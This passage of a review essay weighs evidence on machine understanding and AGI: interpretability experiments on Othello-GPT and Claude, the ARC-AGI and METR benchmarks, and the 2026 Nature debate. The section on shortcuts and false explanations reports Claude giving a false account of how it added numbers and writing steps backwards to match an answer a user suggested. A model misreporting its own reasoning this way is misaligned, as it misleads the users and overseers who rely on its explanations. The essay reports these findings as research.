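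After the intervention, the network's predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. Li and colleagues counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Across 1,000 altered positions, the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 after it. They also created 1,000 positions that can never occur in a legal game, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for them. In those positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

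Later work supports the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes do work on the same network if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

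Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on form alone, in this case lists of moves, can recover the position of the board and not just learn which moves tend to follow which. It is less clear how far this extends to language, because a list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, while no collection of English sentences determines the state of the world so completely. Bender and Koller could also argue that the network, which has no connection to a real board, has learned the structure of the game without learning what its symbols refer to.

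### Maps of colour and direction

Some studies have found similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. Mostafa Abdou and others found that in BERT, a Google language model trained without images, the arrangement of activations for colour words resembled a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could learn, from suitable prompts, to connect words for colours and directions with positions in a real colour space or a simple spatial world.

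This map relates words only to other words, so it does not identify which part of it corresponds to the color red. Patel and Pavlick's result suggests that a model that has the map can learn this with little help. However, a resemblance between two maps, like a successful probe, does not show whether a large model uses its representations. To find that out, researchers have to change the representations.

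### Multi-step reasoning and planning

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, they built an imitation of the model from 30 million simpler units (features), many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

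In one case, the model had to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

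The researchers also tested whether the model represents concepts separately from words by asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The English and Chinese words for "small" look nothing alike, so the shared features represent something more abstract than the form of a word.

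The model also planned ahead when it wrote verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

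Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method had worked on them. It gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more cases with another method. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word later. They could then swap one word's pattern for another's partway through a computation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When they swapped the pattern for "spider" for the pattern for "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared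 in the question or the answer.

Across 50 questions of this type, a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained a trace of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, which indicates that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

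They also tested whether different processes in the model could use the same representation. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, which also included months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method can detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may have caused some of the failures.

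An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why finding information with a probe is not enough to show that a model uses it. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, along with various tasks, and could read the word "Spanish" in the activations about equally often in every task. When they replaced it with "French", the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was not using the information for that task.

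### Shortcuts and false explanations

A language model can do well on a comprehension test by relying on words that hint at the right answer rather than by understanding the text. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao of BERT, which had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Niven and Kao added reworded items that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer. BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

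Larger models also use methods a person would not expect. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

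This looks more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single procedure for addition. But the rules were not limited to explicit sums. The same table helped the model produce the year 1995 when it completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal founded around 1960. Rules that work in such different settings are more general than memorised answers, though they may fail where a single procedure would not.

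The model's explanation of how it added was false. It learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written and learned to add through a different part of its training, so the two did not have to match. In another test, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked backwards to write steps that led to that answer. When asked for the square root of 64, it calculated the correct answer, 8, whatever the user suggested. These results are a good reason not to trust a model's account of its own reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that it does not grasp the subject, because people can recognise a face or judge a sentence ungrammatical without being able to say how.

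### The same verdicts by different criteria

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Edoardo Loru, Walter Quattrociocchi and others had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus report in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used systematically different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, citing the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material explicitly described the evidence as uncertain.

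Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the models produce what sounds plausible instead of weighing evidence. They compare the models to pigeons in a 1964 experiment that learned to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but few people would infer that the birds understood what a person is in the way humans do.

The comparison shows why we shouldn't infer how a system works from its answers alone. It has less force against the experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude, which examined the processes behind the answers. Models that use different criteria from people still have criteria, and two people who agree about a newspaper may also have different reasons. The models' overconfidence is more damaging, because it suggests that they had not understood what "uncertain" implies for a verdict. But a person can know what the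 word means and still be overconfident, so the result is stronger evidence of poor judgement than of a failure to grasp meaning.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Each successful experiment covers only a small part of what a model does. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. This translation matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Lindsey reports Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described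 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers wrongly concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. He claims that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the idea little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

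This uncertainty affects negative conclusions more than positive ones. One successful intervention is enough to show that a model uses a representation of spiders to answer a question, but if researchers find no such representation, their method may just have missed it.

### Representations and Searle's question

The experiments can determine whether a model has structured representations and uses them, and in the cases above it does. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what the word means. Nonzero proposes that a system understands if it processes information broadly as human brains do when people experience understanding. By that standard, the experiments are direct evidence, although a full comparison would require knowing much more about the brain. Bender and Koller had already accepted in 2020 that internal representations capture something about meaning, such as which words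 are similar, but they denied that the representations are meaning, because nothing inside the network connects them to the world.

Searle's question is harder to answer by experiment. Suppose the man in the Chinese room is doing a language model's calculations by hand, and someone alters the numbers on his scratch paper the way Gurnee and colleagues altered Claude's activations. His answer to the question about legs changes from the Chinese for "eight" to the Chinese for "six", but he still does not know that the question was about an animal. Searle could therefore accept all these results and still deny that the program understands anything. But supporters of the systems reply can now point to something in the system that works as a representation of a spider, as well as to its correct answers.

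None of the interventions detects experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found and the "global workspace". In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, this workspace makes information consciously available throughout the human brain. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a similarity of function and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

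## Tests that compare machines with people

Researchers compare the abilities of machines and people by giving both the same tasks. The results can mislead if a model's training data included the test questions, or very similar ones, because the model can then answer from memory. This problem is called contamination. Results can also mislead if a test lacks construct validity, which means that it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a vocabulary quiz is a poor measure of reasoning.

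### Five minutes with a judge

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version of Turing's game. Each judge spent five minutes in simultaneous text conversations with a person and a program, then said which was the person. They ran the test with students and again with people recruited online. They published their plan in advance and assigned the programs at random. A program that judges could not tell from a person would be picked as the person about 50% of the time.

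Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, which was not reliably different from chance. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 21%, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's words into questions, scored 23%.

The usual objection is that judges are easy to fool, and nearly a quarter of those who talked to ELIZA, a program with no knowledge of anything, did take it for a person. Many judges also just made small talk, which language models handle well. But judges who could not tell people from programs at all would have picked ELIZA half the time, so the test did expose poor imitators. GPT-4.5 could pass as a person in five minutes of casual conversation with untrained judges, but an expert with an hour would be much harder to deceive.

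Construct validity is the more serious problem. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when Jones and Bergen instructed it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but 36% without this persona. The instructions changed the model's manner without improving its reasoning, and that was enough to turn a clear failure into a clear pass. The test therefore measures how well a system passes for a particular kind of stranger, which is close to what Turing proposed but only loosely related to the range of work a machine can do.

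### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI is the set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, regardless of how human the test taker seems. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules draw only on notions that small children have, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Wide reading and practice on other puzzles are not supposed to help much.

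AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version, from 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how systems improved. In 2020 the winner of an earlier contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that language models trained to reason at length could also solve such puzzles. Models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in 2026.

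ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that need several steps of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% mark required for the grand prize. Commercial models, which are not bound by the contest's computing limits, score higher. On ARC Prize's official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has 95.8% on the second version and 98.5% on the first.

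The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 people with no training and gives the human score as 100%. That score means people could solve every puzzle between them, but the average person scores lower. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that a system from the company Poetiq had already beaten that average.

Private test puzzles were meant to rule out contamination, but the ARC Prize Foundation now thinks that they did not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles look familiar to the model even if it has never seen one of them. The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3, which received the puzzles as grids of digits. The prompt did not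 mention ARC-AGI or explain which digit stood for which colour, but Gemini wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and these are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, though the test does not show how much this raised its score.

In the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which is higher than the previous year's winning score. A network of that size can do hardly anything else, so narrow AI can achieve a moderate score on these puzzles.

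### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a handful of keys, an undo button and sometimes the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as door keys or flowers, and tried to avoid resembling existing games.

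*Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for official tests and 55 reserved for the contest. The foundation wants the private games to differ in kind from the public ones, so that training on imitations of the public games helps less.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The credit for a completed level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the machine's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and a machine takes 40, it gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people tested, so a typical person would also lose some credit. When the foundation says that humans score 100%, it again means that people can complete every game.

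ARC-AGI-3 was built to show how far AI was from human learning. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on it. By July GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

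### The same model in two set-ups

Astra's two scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A person playing under the same conditions would forget their reasoning after each move and have to rely on a notepad. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game instead of dropping them.

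| Model | Standard harness | Best listed result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had started the argument over harnesses in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It blamed GPT-5.6's low score on the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard approach, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

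Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. A common harness is a sensible way to compare one company's model with another's, and by that measure Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a comparison with people should let the model keep its earlier reasoning too. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6's low score, so most of Astra's success must come from the model.

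ARC Prize found from Astra's notes that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Contest entries with much less computing power work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and no internet connection. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then record in files which guesses they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The system does not adjust the model's parameters on the test games, so it keeps whatever it learns about a game in its notes and the text the model is currently working with.

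That is learning from little experience, and memorised answers can't easily explain it. It is less clear whether the learning is human-like. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a person and a model can need the same number of actions without forming the same ideas about the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend mainly on perception, not planning, although the designers meant the reasoning to be the hard part. People see a picture, while the model may get thousands of numbers and have to find the shapes in them. If that is right, part of the rise in scores since March came from models getting better at reading grids.

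The score also leaves out the amount of computing used. The official run of Astra with the adapter cost about $19,000, or some $340 for each of the 55 games, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency requirement in one kind of game, when efficiency is measured by the number of actions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI", and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation evidently agrees that something is still missing, because it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new version will test whether a system can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

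### Scoring a model like a person

While ARC-AGI tests one ability in depth, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover them all. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and finding which results correlate.

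The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues specified many kinds of task for each domain rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can put these tasks to a system by hand. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, recalling the gist of a film or keeping to a musical beat.

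| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

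The score for memory storage is zero because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot learn anything lasting from a conversation. Unless the software around it saves notes, it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have changed a great deal since those two. For example, GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of them. A current model would probably do much better on reasoning, but the old totals don't show how far it has caught up on memory.

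GPT-5's scores are a clear case of a jagged profile, in which a system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. It got full marks in mathematics but none for remembering new information from one day to the next, a combination that is rare in people without a neurological disorder. Such profiles make human tests harder to interpret when a machine takes them. People's results on different mental tests tend to go together, so a short test can indicate a broad ability. This may not be true of language models, so a good result on a list-learning task may show only that the model can learn lists.

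The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the jaggedness to training. It says reasoning models do well where they already have enough knowledge of a field and developers can check answers exactly, as in programming and mathematics, but do worse elsewhere. Human reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to knowledge of a field, according to the foundation. This overstates human ability, because people also reason better about familiar subjects, as Pennachin and Goertzel pointed out. But the account does explain why a model can prove a theorem and then fail at a task a child can do.

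### Averages and weak points

Adding up points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. If a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is (9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The choice of mean therefore determines whether the system is rated 90% of the way to AGI or 0%.

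Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average flatters current systems, because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs long-term memory. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains, as fractions of 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

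These figures depend heavily on the number used in place of a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make every average with p at or below 0 equal to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. It would be roughly 30% with a floor of one thousandth and about 4% with one trillionth. No measurement of GPT-5 supports one floor over another. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 are closer to 24% than to 58%, his figure for the ordinary average. But percentages from different tests are not on a common scale, and ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen above 90%.

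If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. Which average describes progress better depends on whether something else can make up for the missing ability. Poor memory may be only a nuisance for a system that can keep good notes in files, but it rules out most jobs for a system that can't.

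Whichever average is used, a system can reach 100% only if it has full marks in every domain, so Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Fourati about what an AGI is. They disagree about the figure that people quote, which is how far GPT-5 was from being one.

### Percentiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's protocol of March 2026 compares a system with a sample of adults on ten faculties and reports the results separately, without adding them up, so that weaknesses stay visible. A system that beats 850 out of 1,000 people at reasoning and 300 at learning would be at the 85th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for learning.

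Burnell and colleagues also set stricter conditions for the tests. The questions should be private, to prevent contamination, and an outside party should audit the questions and results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because people and machines can both do well or badly on one format for reasons unrelated to the ability. Giving people and machines the same tools is awkward, because psychologists usually test people without tools, while AI systems would take these tests with theirs.

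They expect that a system below the median in any faculty would struggle with at least some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample in each of them. Even that result would be weak evidence of expertise, because a competent engineering student may be at the 99th percentile in mathematics in a sample of ordinary adults and still be far from a research mathematician.

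So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Running the same model twice on a complex task can give very different results, so each percentile would need a margin of error. The researchers also stress that tests of mental faculties cannot replace testing a system on the work it is meant to do.

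### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to work. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time that a skilled person needs. METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, while METR times them. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours.
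2. AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time grows.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% or 80% is the time horizon for that success rate.

An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% horizon for the same model. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If its odds are even on 12-hour tasks, they are two to one on 6-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on 3-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours. If a headline gives a time horizon without the success rate, readers can therefore misjudge the horizon by a factor of four.

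In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, on 20 April, the highest figure was about an hour and a half, according to Forecasting Research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the May estimate, so it does not measure what AI can do in December.

The three hours refer to how long the tasks take a person. The model may finish in ten minutes or run all night. A three-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do four-fifths of everything that takes an office worker three hours, because the test tasks have clear instructions and most can be scored automatically, whereas much real work involves vague requests, colleagues and changing goals. Developers have also trained their models hardest on software, so a model with a three-hour horizon in programming may have a much shorter one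 in, say, planning a wedding.

The human times are uncertain as well. The people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the code they were working on. Someone who had maintained that code for years might do a three-hour task in well under an hour. Long tasks are also expensive to create and time, so there are few of them. As models improve, the estimates depend increasingly on these few tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can shift the estimates by hours.

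## Systems in use and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Because tests leave out so much of real work, researchers also look at what AI systems do in use. A system that solves a previously unsolved problem cannot have learned the answer in training, as it might have for a test question, and a project that lasts for weeks shows whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. But successes in use are harder to interpret than test scores, because companies publicise successes, seldom list failures, and often do not say how much people helped or how much computing the work took. A 2026 dispute in the journal Nature about whether AGI already exists drew on both kinds of evidence.

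### The case that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence* that current language models are generally intelligent. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

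Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, writes that they do not require a general intelligence to be perfect or to master every field, because no person meets that standard. They also do not require it to resemble a human mind, because the brain is only one possible design, or to be a superintelligence.

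They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues think the best models had already reached the first two tiers. They argue by inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Like supporters of the other-minds reply to Searle, they ask us to judge machines as we judge people, by what they say and do. No single answer proves intelligence, but the evidence accumulates, and they point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

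This standard compares a model with one individual, so it is lower than in definitions that require expert work in every occupation. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, found it too low because a model has far more memory, data and energy than any person. The commenter compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. The complaint is fair as a point about efficiency, but the projectile's real shortcoming is that it cannot steer or land, so the corresponding question is what a language model still cannot do.

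### Answers to the main objections

Some critics say that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. In the discussion of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here*, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities but dismiss one of them, controlling a body, as "anthropocentric bias". This objection holds only if moving a hand counts as a cognitive task, and most current definitions exclude physical work. Will Conner adds that the critics' real concern is whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings. An agent that runs code and reads the error messages gets far more feedback than a chatbot that answers one question.

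Another objection is that language models need vastly more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the two sides can agree on how much data a model used and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

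Models also produce confidently worded falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. A commenter on Daily Nous responds that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This difference matters more in practice, because an employer needs some sign of which parts of someone's work are doubtful in order to check them.

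The hardest objection is that models do not form independent goals. Chen and colleagues accept this, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. Conner thinks a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues for this requirement on the grounds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so someone must decide what is worth doing. If the user always makes that decision, the user has the general intelligence rather than the model.

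This argument conflates final aims with the intermediate goals that serve them. Most employees pursue aims that others set, and we do not think them less intelligent for it, but they must choose the intermediate steps themselves. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that reasoning models already set subgoals, track them and try another approach when one fails. Developers have a safety reason not to let products choose their final aims, so the lack of self-chosen aims may reflect a design decision more than a limit on ability.

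### The reply in Nature

Quattrociocchi and colleagues published a short reply in Nature and a longer version on Gary Marcus's blog. They argue that test scores are poor evidence of flexibility, because a test isolates a narrow skill and developers train their models on similar material. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, which suggests that they had not relied on it. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the material.

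They also argue that similar answers can come from different processes, as in the study where models and people gave news sources similar ratings but used different criteria. They add that in early 2026 models had no persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning, and needed people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also report that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns. Low returns could result from unreliable systems, but also from firms being slow to reorganise their work around a capable new technology.

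Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they say included reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and "autonomous goal-directed behavior". But the early definitions differed on autonomy. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition included autonomy, while Gubrud's did not. Legg and Hutter's measure, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, does not require an agent to choose its own aims, because the environment supplies the reward.

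### Whether the process matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He cites the familiar example of a giant look-up table, which could in principle answer every typed question correctly without being intelligent. He also denies that treating people and machines differently is biased. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting appearances after learning that a factory has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, knowing that engineers built a system to produce human-like text should make us less willing to infer intelligence from the text.

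Maudlin is right that intelligence is not defined as giving good answers, and that an inference to the best explanation must use all the evidence. But some of that evidence now favours the view that the machines are intelligent. The experiments on Claude and Othello-GPT found that the models used intermediate steps and internal representations, which a look-up table does not have. Maudlin also assumes the point in dispute when he treats language models as a real example of an unintelligent system that gives good answers.

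The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that settling the question doesn't require weighing hypotheses. He compares it to whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller do real magic, which nobody needs to investigate because we know that their methods only create illusions. He borrows Searle's premise that programs handle only the form of symbols, and concludes that computers likewise only simulate intelligence. He also argues that the definition used by Chen and colleagues is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence.

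Listing the tasks easily removes the circularity. The comparison with magic has a more serious weakness, which is that a conjurer only makes a coin appear to vanish, while a program that writes a valid proof has actually written one. Feser's argument, like Searle's, is about understanding rather than ability.

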